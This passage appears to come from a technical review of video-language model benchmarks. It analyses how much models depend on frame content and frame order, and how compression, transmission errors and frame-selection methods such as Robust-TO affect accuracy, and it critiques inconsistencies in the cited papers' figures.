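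VDG = (single − black) + (shuffled − single) + (original − shuffled).

The first difference measures how much a single frame adds, the second how much having different frames adds, and the third how much their order adds.

On the 600 questions from Video-MME, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 33.3% with a black screen, 42.5% with a single frame, 57.2% with shuffled frames and 63.0% with the original clip. The single frame added 9.2 points, the other frames 14.7 and the correct order 5.8, for a VDG of 29.7 points. The table shows results for this model and seven of the other fifteen open-weight models, with scores in per cent and gains in points.

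| Model | Black | Single | Shuffled | Original | Gain from one frame | Gain from more frames | Gain from order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.2 | 42.0 | 55.0 | 57.2 | 5.8 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 63.0 | 9.2 | 14.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7 | 48.2 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 10.5 | 14.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 51.4 | 8.1 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
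| InternVL2-8B | 31.2 | 42.0 | 57.5 | 58.3 | 10.8 | 15.5 | 0.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 45.2 | 44.8 | 45.2 | 45.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 34.2 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1 | 44.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 9.2 | 18.5 | 1.0 |

For most models, seeing different frames improves performance more than anything else. This also limits how redundant the frames can be. If every frame contained the evidence, a single frame would work as well as the shuffled set. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single frame gave only 38% of the benefit of the shuffled set, so much of the evidence must be missing from many frames. But the single frame was chosen at random, and a well-chosen one might have done much better, so the result doesn't mean that the questions require a model to combine several frames.

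Lee describes the contribution of order as near zero and writes that no current architecture uses it at this sampling rate. The results for Qwen2.5-VL don't fit that description. Order added 5.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, a net gain of 35 questions. Even if 150 answers changed, chance would typically move the net result by only about 12. For the 72-billion-parameter model, order added 7.8 points, the most for any of the sixteen models and almost a quarter of its VDG. Order helped thirteen of the sixteen models, made no difference to one and slightly hurt two, with an average gain of 2.3 points.

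The gain from frame order should also be judged against the number of questions that need it. Feng and colleagues put 13.7% of Video-MME questions in their temporal group. If losing frame order affected only those questions, even a perfect model that fell to guessing on all of them would lose only about 10 points. Lee's gain of 7.8 points is therefore not obviously small for this benchmark, although the comparison is rough because Lee used a different mix of questions.

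### Answers without any pictures

Accuracy on a benchmark can depend heavily on the frames but very little on their order. On EgoSchema, three models scored 51% to 60% with the video and 21% to 32% with a black screen, for an average VDG of 28.5 points. Yet LLaVA-OneVision kept about 99% of its EgoSchema accuracy when Ahn's team shuffled the frames. Although the two results come from different models, they suggest that EgoSchema mostly tests what appears in a clip.

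In other tests, the wording of the question reveals the answer. On MVBench's questions about changes of scene, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 94% with the clip and 86% with a black screen. Lee attributes the high black-screen score to wording that names the change. On questions about changes in an object's state, however, the same model scored 56% with the clip and 28% without it.

A black screen and no video may give different baselines. GPT-4o answered up to 50% of Video-MME questions correctly in the text-only test by Feng and colleagues. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 33% with a black screen in Lee's test, though on a different selection of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 23.7%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because it sometimes declined to choose. If so, its VDG of 31.5 points, the second highest of the twenty models, overstates its use of the video.

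Lee also argues that a model's accuracy does not always indicate its visual dependency. Some of the results support this. Nemotron Nano 12B and Qwen2-VL-2B had similar accuracy on the original clips (44.0% and 47.2%), but their VDGs were 2.5 and 15.9 points.

The main statistical example is less convincing. On MVBench, InternVL2-8B beat Qwen2-VL-7B by 74.2% to 67.0% with the video, but only by 47.6% to 46.0% with a black screen. The more accurate model therefore gained more from the video, as one would expect if accuracy measured visual understanding.

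### Weaknesses of the four-step test

Sampling one frame every four seconds was too sparse to test the order of fast events. An action that lasts one second appears in one frame at most, so opening a drawer and closing it could produce the same single frame. The gain from order therefore comes from events that are several seconds apart.

Lee tested sampling rates from 0.5 to 24 frames a second to try to rule out sparse sampling as an explanation. But the tests compared only the original clip with a black screen, on 100 questions about temporal reasoning, and never shuffled the frames. They can therefore measure whether more frames increase the total benefit of the video, but not how much of that benefit comes from frame order. Qwen2-VL-7B's VDG rose from −1 point at up to two frames a second to between 10.5 and 13.2 points at four or more, although the paper describes the values as flat.

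A table of VDG by task has a more obvious error. It lists temporal-reasoning gaps of 25, 16 and 18 points for the three main models, but the text gives a range of 0 to 9, and another table lists 8 for LLaVA-Video and 10 for InternVL2. The row with the high values is almost identical to the action-reasoning row above it, so it is probably a copying mistake. However, the four Qwen2.5-VL models did have large gaps on temporal reasoning, from 12.7 to 26.0 points, so the video clearly helped them with these questions.

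InternVL2.5-78B scored 45.2% with the original clip, with shuffled frames and with a black screen. Lee concludes that its answers came entirely from language, but a software fault that kept the pictures from reaching the model would also produce identical scores. Lee ran this model and five others with 4-bit quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory and may damage its vision. The five included Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the model with the largest gain from frame order. Lee is the paper's only author, and an independent run of the published code would be especially useful for the models with strange results.

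The Qwen3-VL scores also need checking. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.4%, almost 12 points below the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B from the previous generation. Lee suggests that the newer models get nearly everything from a single frame. A problem with the prompt, the timestamps or the way the test extracted answers could also explain the drop. Comparing the scores with the developers' published results, then rerunning the models with the developers' settings, would help decide between these explanations.

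### Do models ignore order, or do the questions not need it?

Neither ordinary shuffling nor the four groups of questions can settle this. Feng's team defined the groups by shuffling, so if GPT-4o and Gemini ignored order altogether, few questions would count as temporal, regardless of their content. A better test changes the order of events so that the correct answer changes too.

Ahn and colleagues tested models on instructional and other multi-event videos from two datasets, MECD and HiREST. Each video had three to six events, and a model had to put written descriptions of them in the order shown. The team then rearranged the events in the video and asked again. In one example, someone arranges stones, lights pine needles and finally looks at the ashes. GPT-4o gave this order correctly, but it gave the same order again after the team swapped the first and last events.

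In the table, "same answer" is the share of videos for which the model repeated its earlier order, among those it got right originally and wrong after the rearrangement. All values are percentages.

| Model | MECD, original | MECD, rearranged | Same answer | HiREST, original | HiREST, rearranged | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.6 | 1.8 | 85.7 | 26.7 | 2.7 | 78.2 |
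| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.6 | 2.6 | 93.2 | 25.3 | 2.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 2.1 | 80.0 | 35.8 | 1.7 | 83.5 |

The models apparently chose the most plausible sequence over the one in the video. A model that does this can also answer order questions correctly after an ordinary shuffle, because the plausible answer is still the right one. Many of its correct answers would not show whether it had followed the order.

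But the models were wrong on most of the original videos too. They may have had trouble matching the descriptions to the footage, and if so, guessing the usual order was sensible. A human score on the rearranged videos would show how hard the matching is.

The same team's benchmark, VECTOR, uses videos that join unrelated short clips, such as someone swimming followed by someone eating spaghetti, so the events have no expected order. The models recognise the actions in single clips with an average accuracy of about 90%. In the main task, a model must list four or eight events in order, choosing from 20 possible actions.

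Three of the scores separate recognition from ordering. "All correct" is the share of videos for which the whole list was right. "Events named" is the share of events the model listed, in any order. "Longest ordered part" is the largest share of a video's events that the model listed in the right relative order. If the last two scores are equal, the model correctly ordered every event it named.

| Model and number of events | All correct | Events named | Longest ordered part |
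|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, 4 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o, 4 | 80.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 4 | 78.0 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 4 | 23.0 | 81.1 | 73.3 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B, 4 | 2.3 | 75.5 | 55.1 |
| Humans, 8 | 80.0 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o, 8 | 51.7 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8 | 59.3 | 87.8 | 86.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 8 | 0.3 | 79.6 | 57.9 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B, 8 | 0.0 | 71.0 | 37.0 |

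GPT-4o and Gemini put nearly every event they recognised in the right order, so most of their errors on sequences of eight events come from naming the wrong action, not from putting events in the wrong order. Yet their scores hardly changed when Feng's team shuffled ordinary benchmark clips. Since both models can use order, their scores must have stayed flat, at least for these two models, largely because the benchmark questions can be answered without it.

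The smaller open models are weaker at ordering. With eight events, the longest correctly ordered part of VideoLLaMA2's lists was about half the number of events it named, which is roughly what a random order would give and close to how a bag-of-frames model would behave. LLaVA-OneVision's share was 73%, clearly better than random but far below the 99% that GPT-4o and Gemini reached. LLaVA-OneVision's flat scores probably reflect both undemanding questions and limited use of order.

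All the models in the table date from 2024. In the more recent Moment-Video tests, the effect of shuffling also depended on the question. Shuffling lowered scores on counting questions but not on questions about whether an event had occurred.

The same weakness in the benchmarks appears when a model gets better at ordering events. Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision-7B on detailed descriptions of events and had it describe each video before answering. The share of four-event lists it got fully correct rose from 23.0% to 41.7%, but its scores on nine existing benchmarks rose by only 0.1 to 2.4 points. The gain on TVBench was just 0.1 points, even though shuffling frames hurts performance more there than on any other benchmark in the team's comparison. TVBench may test kinds of temporal understanding that this training didn't improve, such as tracking an object's movement.

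A model can also list events in the right order and still answer questions about that order incorrectly. When GPT-4o listed eight events, it put 87% of them in the right position. When asked for the position of a named event, it was right only 46% of the time. Another task used a short, repeating pattern of events with one inserted that didn't belong, and required the position of the inserted event. GPT-4o scored 13% to 22%, not far above the 10% to 14% expected from guessing, while people scored 80% to 95%. Some questions about order may therefore measure counting or reasoning more than perception, and a low score on them is weak evidence that a model didn't see what happened first.

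## Compression and transmission errors

Nearly every clip that a video-language model receives has already lost some detail, because cameras and websites compress video to save space. Further compression did much less harm in one 2026 study than in another. When Lee compressed Video-MME clips heavily, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B fell only from 61.1% to 60.2%. In tests by He and colleagues, 23 models lost an average of 11.0 points when given clips with a lower bitrate. The studies used different settings, questions and models, and any of these differences might explain the gap.

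### How a codec stores video

A codec consists of an encoder, which compresses video, and a decoder, which reconstructs it. Most codecs, including the common H.264, save space by exploiting the similarity between neighbouring frames. The encoder stores an occasional key frame as a complete picture. It divides each frame in between into blocks and, for each block, looks for a similar one in a frame it has already encoded, then stores the displacement, called a motion vector. It also stores the residual, the difference between the predicted block and the real one. Motion vectors may not follow real objects, because the encoder chooses matches to save space, and in a uniform area such as a blank wall many matches are equally good.

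Most of the loss comes from quantization. The encoder converts each residual into numbers that describe coarse and fine patterns in the block, divides each number by a step size and rounds the result. In H.264, the quantization parameter (QP) runs from 0 to 51, and the step size doubles whenever QP rises by 6:

step size ≈ 2<sup>(QP − 4)/6</sup>.

At QP 18 the step is about 5, so a value of 120 stays the same and a value of 12 becomes 10. At QP 38 the step is about 50, so 120 becomes roughly 100 and 12 rounds to zero. Small values often describe faint texture and fine edges, so strong compression removes these details first and leaves the large shapes. A viewer may still see that a car is turning when its number plate is unreadable.

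Users rarely set QP directly. With a constant rate factor (CRF), the encoder varies QP from frame to frame to keep visual quality roughly constant. With a bitrate limit, it has a fixed number of bits per second, so QP must rise when a lot is moving. A limit that hardly affects an interview can therefore cause visible blocking in a football match.

### How one lost packet spreads

Networks send compressed video in packets. If a packet is lost, the decoder can't rebuild part of a frame, and it usually fills the gap with something plausible, such as the same area of the previous frame. The next frame is encoded as a set of changes to the original picture, but the decoder applies them to the damaged one. The error stays on screen, often smearing as objects move, until the next key frame replaces the whole picture.

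The distance between key frames therefore matters as much as the number of lost packets. Suppose that each frame depends on the one before it, that a key frame comes every N frames, and that the network damages each frame's data independently with probability q. The frame in position j after the start of a group is clean only if it and all the earlier frames in the group arrived safely, which has probability (1 − q)<sup>j</sup>. Averaging over the group gives the share of clean frames:

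(1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>) / (Nq).

| Frames damaged directly | Frames with some error, key frame every 30 frames | Frames with some error, key frame every 250 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 1% | 14% | 64% |

These figures count a frame as damaged however small the error is, and an error may cover only a corner of the picture. Encoders also store some blocks without prediction, which repairs those areas early. Damage to a frame that no other frame depends on does not spread.

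Frame sampling determines how much of this damage reaches the model. In the five-minute clip from the first section, with a key frame every 250 frames, one lost packet spoils about 125 frames on average, or a little over four seconds. A loader that takes 32 evenly spaced frames picks at most one spoiled frame, and more than half the time it picks none. Sampling at two frames a second gives the model about eight spoiled frames and nearly 600 clean ones.

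### Four kinds of fault

Strong compression is a whole-clip corruption. The other common faults leave some of the video intact.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Frames that reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong compression | The encoder discards detail | All of them lack detail |
| Bit errors | Some stored values change | Smeared or blocky until the next key frame, clean elsewhere |
| Packet loss | Part of the stream never arrives | Smeared, frozen or missing for a while, clean elsewhere |
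| Truncation | The end of the clip never arrives | Clean up to the cut, then none |

A single wrong bit can corrupt more than one value. Codecs store values in codes of different lengths, so a decoder that misreads one code may also misread those after it until it reaches a point where it can resume decoding correctly. With packet loss, by contrast, the decoder can normally identify which data is missing and try to conceal the gap.

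Truncation is hard to notice because every remaining frame looks normal. If a five-minute clip is cut off after three minutes, a loader that spreads 32 frames over the remaining video will sample every 5.6 seconds instead of every 9.4. The model may do slightly better on questions about the first three minutes, but it has no frames for answering questions about the last two. Some files store their index at the end, so a truncated copy may not open at all.

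A clip can be shortened without being corrupted if the question fits the shorter version. For some questions about natural driving footage, He and colleagues deliberately end the clip at a chosen moment, for instance to ask what will happen next. The annotators wrote those questions and answers for the shortened clip, so the scores don't measure how much accidentally losing the rest would harm performance.

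Earlier research on packet loss, including the benchmark by Yi and colleagues, mostly covered video classifiers. In *Lost in Transmission*, Chang and Fu (2022) simulated network errors, which smeared colours and dropped frames. The harm varied with the task and dataset, depending on how much temporal context the task required. They also found apparent network damage in the Kinetics-400 clips, so some supposedly clean baselines may already include slight damage. None of the question-answering benchmarks described so far tests packet loss or accidental truncation, though GRAPE-Bench comes closest by including bit errors.

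### The flat CRF curve

Lee re-encoded the Video-MME clips with H.264 at five CRF values. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 61.1% on the original clips, 60.9% at CRF 18, 60.7% at CRF 23, 60.6% at CRF 28, 60.4% at CRF 33 and 60.2% at CRF 38. Lee describes equally flat curves for LLaVA-Video-7B and InternVL2-8B but, according to a footnote, ran those two models only on the original clips and at CRF 38.

The intermediate values for Qwen2-VL also look odd. There were 100 action recognition questions, so accuracy should be a whole-number percentage, yet the table gives 67.8%, 67.5% and 67.3%. For temporal reasoning, it gives 54.5% on the original clips, while another table in the same paper implies 40%. The steady decline of a fraction of a point per level is therefore weak evidence of how accuracy changes between the endpoints.

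The result at CRF 38 has some separate support, because Lee counted how many of the 600 answers changed in each direction.

| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32 | 27 | −5 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 28 | 25 | −3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 25 | 28 | +3 |

Chance alone could easily produce these net changes, but a modest real effect is also possible. With 59 changed answers, the uncertainty for Qwen2-VL is about 15 questions either way, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of almost 2, and a loss of 11 points is very unlikely.

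### Changes that cancel

Lee calls the flat scores a robustness illusion because about 5% of answers change in each direction at CRF 38 and almost cancel out. (The paper's text gives about 10% each way across CRF levels.) Accuracy can therefore stay stable while individual answers change, but these changes are too small to hide a loss as large as the 11.0 points in GRAPE-Bench. Even if compression destroyed the evidence behind all 32 answers that Qwen2-VL newly got wrong, that would be 5.3% of the questions, less than half the GRAPE-Bench loss. Many of the 32 probably weren't caused by lost evidence. When a model rates two options almost equally, a slight change in the picture can switch its answer either way, and the 27 answers that became correct suggest that this happened often.

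Lee also reports that the affected questions were 3.76 times as likely as the full sample to be video-dependent, with a visual dependency gap (VDG) of +1. This would support the idea that compression does its damage where the video matters, but the published counts give a different number. Of 18 sensitive questions, 11 had a VDG of +1 and 7 did not. Of the stable questions, 87 did and 439 did not. The odds ratio is then

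(11 × 439) / (7 × 87) ≈ 7.9.

The 3.76 is an odds ratio comparing 61.1% of the sensitive questions with 29.5% of the full sample. The first percentage is about twice the second.

The source of the 18 questions is also unclear. The table above has 165 changed answers across the three models, 80 of which went from wrong to right. Those 80 can't have a VDG of +1, because that requires a correct answer on the original clip. At most 85 of the 165 (52%) could qualify, so the 61.1% must come from a narrower selection.

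Even with consistent counts, the comparison would be biased towards Lee's conclusion. About half of Qwen2-VL's correct answers on the original clips had a VDG of +1, so if compression turned correct answers into wrong ones at random, about half of those lost answers would also have a VDG of +1. That is well above the 29.5% in the full sample, which includes questions the model never got right. A fairer test would take only the questions a model answered correctly on the original clip and check whether compression causes errors on the video-dependent ones more often than on the rest.

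### A less flat result on MVBench

Lee's results on MVBench show larger losses. At CRF 38, overall accuracy fell by 4.8 points for Qwen2-VL, 1.6 for LLaVA-Video and 2.7 for InternVL2. Part of this drop comes from a task that asks models to tell an action from its opposite, where 30 of the 50 compressed clips failed to decode. Lee excluded these clips because scoring them as wrong produced an apparent change of 48 points. But the compressed average then seems to include only 20 of the task's questions, while the original average includes all 50. Because the models do well on this task, the mismatch would make the compressed average look worse.

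The comparison is cleaner without that task. Judging from the percentages for the other eight, Qwen2-VL lost about 4.0 points, LLaVA-Video 1.3 and InternVL2 1.5. For Qwen2-VL, this is a net loss of 15 correct answers across about 377 questions. If a tenth of its answers changed, as on Video-MME, chance alone would typically produce a net change of about six, so the loss is probably real. Five of the 15 came from questions about whether an object was present, where accuracy fell from 84.8% to 73.9%.

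### GRAPE-Bench's larger losses

He and colleagues compressed one set of daily-life clips to a low bitrate and introduced bit errors into another. The averages over 23 models follow, with accuracy in per cent and changes in percentage points.

| Corruption | Questions | Clean | Corrupted | Change | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bitrate | 2,943 | 80.6 | 69.6 | −11.0 | −13.6 | −11.0 | −8.5 |
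| Bit errors | 2,934 | 80.7 | 76.4 | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.7 | −3.6 |

At low bitrate, every model lost between 8.0 points (Qwen3.5-27B) and 14.7 points (VideoLLaMA3), whereas Lee's result was flat. Differences between models probably don't explain this discrepancy, unless the older models Lee tested were unusually robust to compression.

Part of the gap comes from how much the questions depend on the video. In Lee's main results, the video added about 24 points to Qwen2-VL's accuracy on Video-MME (another of Lee's tables implies 19), so damage to the video could remove roughly that much at most. The GRAPE-Bench models scored 55.6 points above guessing on the clean versions of the low-bitrate clips, so they had perhaps two or three times as much to lose, but they lost about twelve times as many points. Compression removed at least 20% of what the video could have contributed on GRAPE-Bench, compared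 with about 4% on Video-MME. On MVBench, however, Qwen2-VL lost about a fifth of its benefit from the video, in line with GRAPE-Bench, so its nearly flat accuracy on Video-MME doesn't mean it is immune to compression at CRF 38.

Severity probably explains much of the rest. Lee measured picture quality with structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical pictures, and found 0.993 at CRF 18 and still 0.942 at CRF 38. In CLIP's embedding space, CRF 38 moved the clips only a sixth as far as a strong Gaussian blur did. Lee treats the CLIP comparison only as a rough check, since none of the three models uses that exact encoder. The paper on GRAPE-Bench gives neither a bitrate nor a similarity score. Its low-bitrate setting did about as much harm as a wet lens, which suggests strong compression, but inferring severity from the harm is circular when severity is supposed to explain that harm.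 The planned code release should allow a direct comparison of similarity scores.

Resizing could also matter, because the pixel averaging that cancels fine noise may also blend away small compression artifacts. If so, models that receive smaller frames should lose less. InternVL3.5 and MiniCPM-V 4.5 receive frames of 448 pixels, while the Qwen models can receive larger ones for clips of up to about a minute. The table gives the change at low bitrate, in points.

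| Approximate size | Models with 448-pixel frames | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | InternVL3.5: −12.7 | Qwen3.5: −11.0; Qwen3-VL: −11.3 |
| 8 to 9 billion | InternVL3.5: −11.9; MiniCPM-V 4.5: −12.3 | Qwen3.5: −9.3; Qwen3-VL: −10.6 |
| 27 to 38 billion | InternVL3.5: −10.8 | Qwen3.5: −8.0; Qwen3.6: −8.2; Qwen3.8: −9.4 |

The models with small frames lost more in every row. They differ from the Qwen models in many other ways, so frame size may not be the cause, but the result doesn't support the idea that shrinking frames protects a model. Resizing may still explain some of the difference between the two studies, since a high-resolution source has more pixels to average than a low-resolution one.

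### A system that reads the codec's data

In *HIMMEL*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested compression on a system that receives 8 ordinary frames, along with motion vectors and residual maps that describe what happens between them. On the 2,700 questions of Video-MME, the system scored 63.5%, compared with 61.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 32 frames, and used less than a third as many visual tokens.

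Jin and colleagues report only a modest decline for such a system as H.264 compression increased from CRF 18 to 23 and 28. The decline was modest both on all the questions and on the 675 with the most scene changes, which are demanding because an encoder can't predict a new scene from the old one. The system might have been more fragile, since re-encoding a clip can change its motion vectors even when the pictures look the same, and quantization acts on the residuals. The finding agrees with Lee's figures for the same range, where Qwen2-VL lost 0.3 points. CRF 23 is the default in x264, a widely used H.264 encoder, so compression of ordinary strength seems to do little harm. The result doesn't show what happens at CRF 38, where the step size is about three times as large as at CRF 28.

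### Why bit errors might cost less

Every model in GRAPE-Bench lost less performance from bit errors than from low bitrate. Temporal redundancy may explain this. A low bitrate degrades every frame, whereas bit errors may spare the frames between a key frame and the next error, and those frames could contain the evidence a model needs.

This remains a hypothesis, because He and colleagues didn't match the severity of the two faults. They don't report the error rate, the distance between key frames or the share of frames that stayed clean. With more errors or fewer key frames, the order could reverse. The errors may also have damaged only small parts of each frame. If so, the intact parts of the same frame would have kept the score up without information from other frames.

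Comparing models that receive different numbers of frames doesn't settle whether redundancy between frames protects against bit errors. VITA-1.5, which receives at most 16 frames, lost 4.5 points from bit errors and 12.1 from low bitrate. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which receives two frames a second, lost 4.5 and 8.1. If extra frames helped, the ratio of bit-error loss to low-bitrate loss should be lower for Qwen, but it is higher. This doesn't rule out a benefit from redundancy, because errors spoil runs of consecutive frames, so extra samples from the same few seconds are often spoiled together.

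The 4.4-point loss also leaves out the worst outcome of a transmission error, a file that won't open. He et al. decoded each damaged stream and re-encoded it as a valid file, so every model received a playable video. In a real system, some damaged files would fail to open. If 5% of clips failed and the system gave no answer for them, accuracy would fall by about another 4 points, roughly the loss caused by all the smears in GRAPE-Bench.

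One could test the hypothesis by recording which frames in each damaged clip differ from the clean version. If clean frames limit the drop in score, most of the loss should fall on questions whose decisive moment falls in a damaged stretch. This requires questions with a marked start and end for each event, such as the 300 in Moment-Video. Compressing the clean clips until their average picture error matches that of the bit errors would show whether damage does less harm when concentrated in a few stretches than when spread over the whole clip.

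## Training on damaged video and choosing the usable frames

When a model fails on a damaged clip, either the evidence is gone or the model didn't use what was left. Changing the model or its input can help tell these cases apart. If accuracy rises when the model is steered to the clean frames of the same clip, those frames contained evidence it had not used. If training on damaged video raises accuracy, the clips probably contained more evidence than the model could use before, but the training may also have taught it something else, such as the style of the questions.

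### How Robust-TO works

*Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (He, Choi and Yoon, 2026) describes Robust-TO, a system in which a video-language model checks each frame's quality before using it.

A small program first gives every frame three scores, with higher values for worse frames:

- blur = 1 − min(1, V/500), where V is high if the picture has many sharp changes in brightness
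- exposure = 2 × |average brightness − 0.5|, with brightness between 0 and 1
- occlusion = the share of pixels that don't lie on a strong edge

The program rescales each score within the clip so that the best frame gets 0 and the worst gets 1. A frame's disturbance d is the average of its three rescaled scores.

Next, the system selects frames by multiplying their reliability by their relevance to the question:

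s = (1 − d) × similarity between frame and question.

The selector rejects frames with a reliability below 0.55 or a similarity below 0.30, then keeps the 4 to 12 with the highest score s. In one example, a drone video frame of headlights glaring on wet pavement has a high similarity (0.71) to a question about a fountain, but the selector rejects it because of the glare.

The model then splits the question into simpler ones and sends each to a tool, such as an object detector, a tracker or a text reader. The system chooses the tool first by the kind of question, then by the main fault in the frames. If the frames are blurred, it chooses a written caption over object detection, which needs sharp outlines. Each tool returns a result and a confidence score. The system multiplies this score by the average reliability of the worst third of the frames used. If a detector is 90% confident and that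 average is 0.6, the adjusted confidence is 0.54.

Finally, the model sorts the evidence into three tiers. Evidence is high-tier if its confidence is at least 0.7 and d is below 0.3, and low-tier if its confidence is below 0.3 or d is at least 0.7. High-tier evidence determines the answer. The model keeps medium-tier evidence only if it agrees with the high-tier evidence, and uses low-tier evidence only as a last resort.

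He, Choi and Yoon trained the model by reinforcement learning on about 12,000 video questions, rewarding correct answers, high-confidence evidence and the use of tools that need little computation. They added no artificial damage to the training videos, so the system can't have learned what the test corruptions look like.

Because the quality scores are rescaled within each clip, they can rank a clip's frames but can't be used to judge whether the clip as a whole is usable. The least blurred frame gets a blur score of 0 even if the whole clip is blurred, and the blurriest frame in a perfect clip still gets 1.

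### Accuracy with and without Robust-TO

The main test uses 1,028 multiple-choice questions from UrbanVideo-Bench, one of the sources of PVRBench. The team damaged 40% to 60% of the frames in each video, chosen at random, with motion blur, noise, glare, occlusion or low light. The redundancy formula predicts that such partial corruption will often do little harm.

The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the five kinds of damage, and the change in percentage points. Video-R1 is a method for training models to reason about video.

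| Model | Clean | Damaged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 32.2 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3 | 38.1 | −6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 33.4 | 26.5 | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.9 | 17.5 | −9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 39.0 | 31.2 | −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Video-R1 | 43.0 | 38.7 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-7B with Video-R1 | 52.0 | 48.5 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Robust-TO | 50.6 | 47.1 | −3.5 |
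| Qwen3-VL-7B with Robust-TO | 57.3 | 54.3 | −3.0 |

The models without Robust-TO lost 3.5 to 9.4 points. The paper's abstract gives drops of 15 to 30 points, which don't appear in these results, although some of the relative losses are 15% to 30%.

Robust-TO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 29.6 points on damaged clips and by 23.7 points on clean ones. Most of the gain on damaged clips therefore comes from the tools and training making the model better at these questions in general, rather than better at handling damage.

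### What frame selection adds

One ablation isolates frame selection by running the system on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without it.

| | Average frames | Clean | Damaged | Loss | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without selection | 32 | 49.1 | 43.5 | 5.6 | 243.7 |
| With selection | 20.7 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 3.6 | 157.6 |

Frame selection raised accuracy on damaged clips by 3.6 points, although it gave the tools fewer frames. The selector adds no new evidence, so the system's 32 frames must already have contained evidence that it failed to use, probably because the extra frames interfered. This is the most direct support so far for the idea that damaged frames can keep a model from using clean ones.

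The size of that effect is less certain. Selection also added 1.6 points on clean clips, which leaves 2.0 points specific to damage. The team trained the two versions separately, so chance differences between runs may account for some of this.

The selector also picks frames for relevance, which helps even on undamaged video. On clean clips from eight tasks, He, Choi and Yoon compared the selected frames with about the same number of evenly spaced ones. Selection raised accuracy from 48.7% to 50.7% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 54.3% to 56.4% with Qwen3-VL-7B. Selecting for relevance alone might therefore have produced part of the gain on damaged clips too.

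The results for noise also suggest that avoiding damaged frames isn't the main source of Robust-TO's advantage. Noise creates sharp changes in brightness across a frame, so the formulas should rate a noisy frame as less blurred and less covered than a clean one, and the selector should do badly on noisy clips. Yet Robust-TO led Video-R1 with the same base model by 8.5 points under both noise and motion blur, and it already led by 7.6 points on clean clips.

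In another ablation, removing frame reliability from the confidence scores lowered accuracy on clean clips from 50.7% to 43.1%. This is similarly puzzling, because reliability should hardly matter when every frame is clean. Perhaps including it helps by lowering the scores of frames that show little except sky or a blank wall.

The team knows which frames it damaged, so it could run a cleaner experiment. It could give an unaided model only the undamaged frames, then compare its performance with that on the same number of frames chosen at random. This would show how much the damaged frames interfere, without any tools, relevance scores or extra training.

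Some of the other figures are unreliable. One table lists an accuracy of 54.3% on damaged clips for Robust-TO with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is higher than its clean score and identical to the main result for Qwen3-VL-7B. A comparison with two older measures of picture quality has the same problem, so it isn't good evidence that the three simple scores work better. The frame counts are also inconsistent, because the system is supposed to keep at most 12 frames but processes 20.7 on average. The larger number may count frames that several tools use.

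Frame selection cuts the time per example by 35%, to 158 seconds, which is still about four times the length of an average clip in the test. That may be acceptable for examining accident footage afterwards, but it is too slow for use in a moving car.

### Agreement between neighbouring frames

Robust-TO mostly discards bad frames. An earlier method, TeCo, instead uses the similarity between neighbouring frames to update a video classifier on damaged test clips, without the correct labels (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Temporal Coherent Test-Time Optimization for Robust Video Classification*).

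TeCo takes two samples from each clip, one of frames spread over the whole clip and one of consecutive frames. It adjusts the classifier to make its prediction on the first sample more confident. For the second, it penalises differences between the features of neighbouring frames, on the assumption that the real scene changes smoothly. It gives more weight to stretches with little change, so that it penalises real motion less. The updates change all the parameters in the early layers but only the normalization parameters in the later ones, which preserves most of what the classifier has learned about actions.

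Averaged over several architectures, TeCo raised accuracy by 6.5% on Mini Kinetics-C and 4.1% on Mini SSV2-C, the corrupted datasets from the classification benchmark described earlier. Tent, which only makes predictions more confident, raised it by 1.9% and 0.9%. The agreement between frames may explain part of the difference, but TeCo also updates more of the network.

This approach should work best when the damage changes from frame to frame, as noise and rain do. A droplet on the lens looks the same in every frame, so the penalty doesn't train the classifier to ignore it. The penalty could also smooth away the motion that a label depends on. This might be why the gain was smaller on SSV2, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

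### Training with ROVA

ROVA, the training method that He, Boo and Yoon introduced with PVRBench, relies on agreement between the clean and damaged versions of a clip. It applies one of PVRBench's four groups of perturbations to each training video and also shuffles the frames. In a foggy clip, the fog still drifts smoothly while the scene behind it appears out of order.

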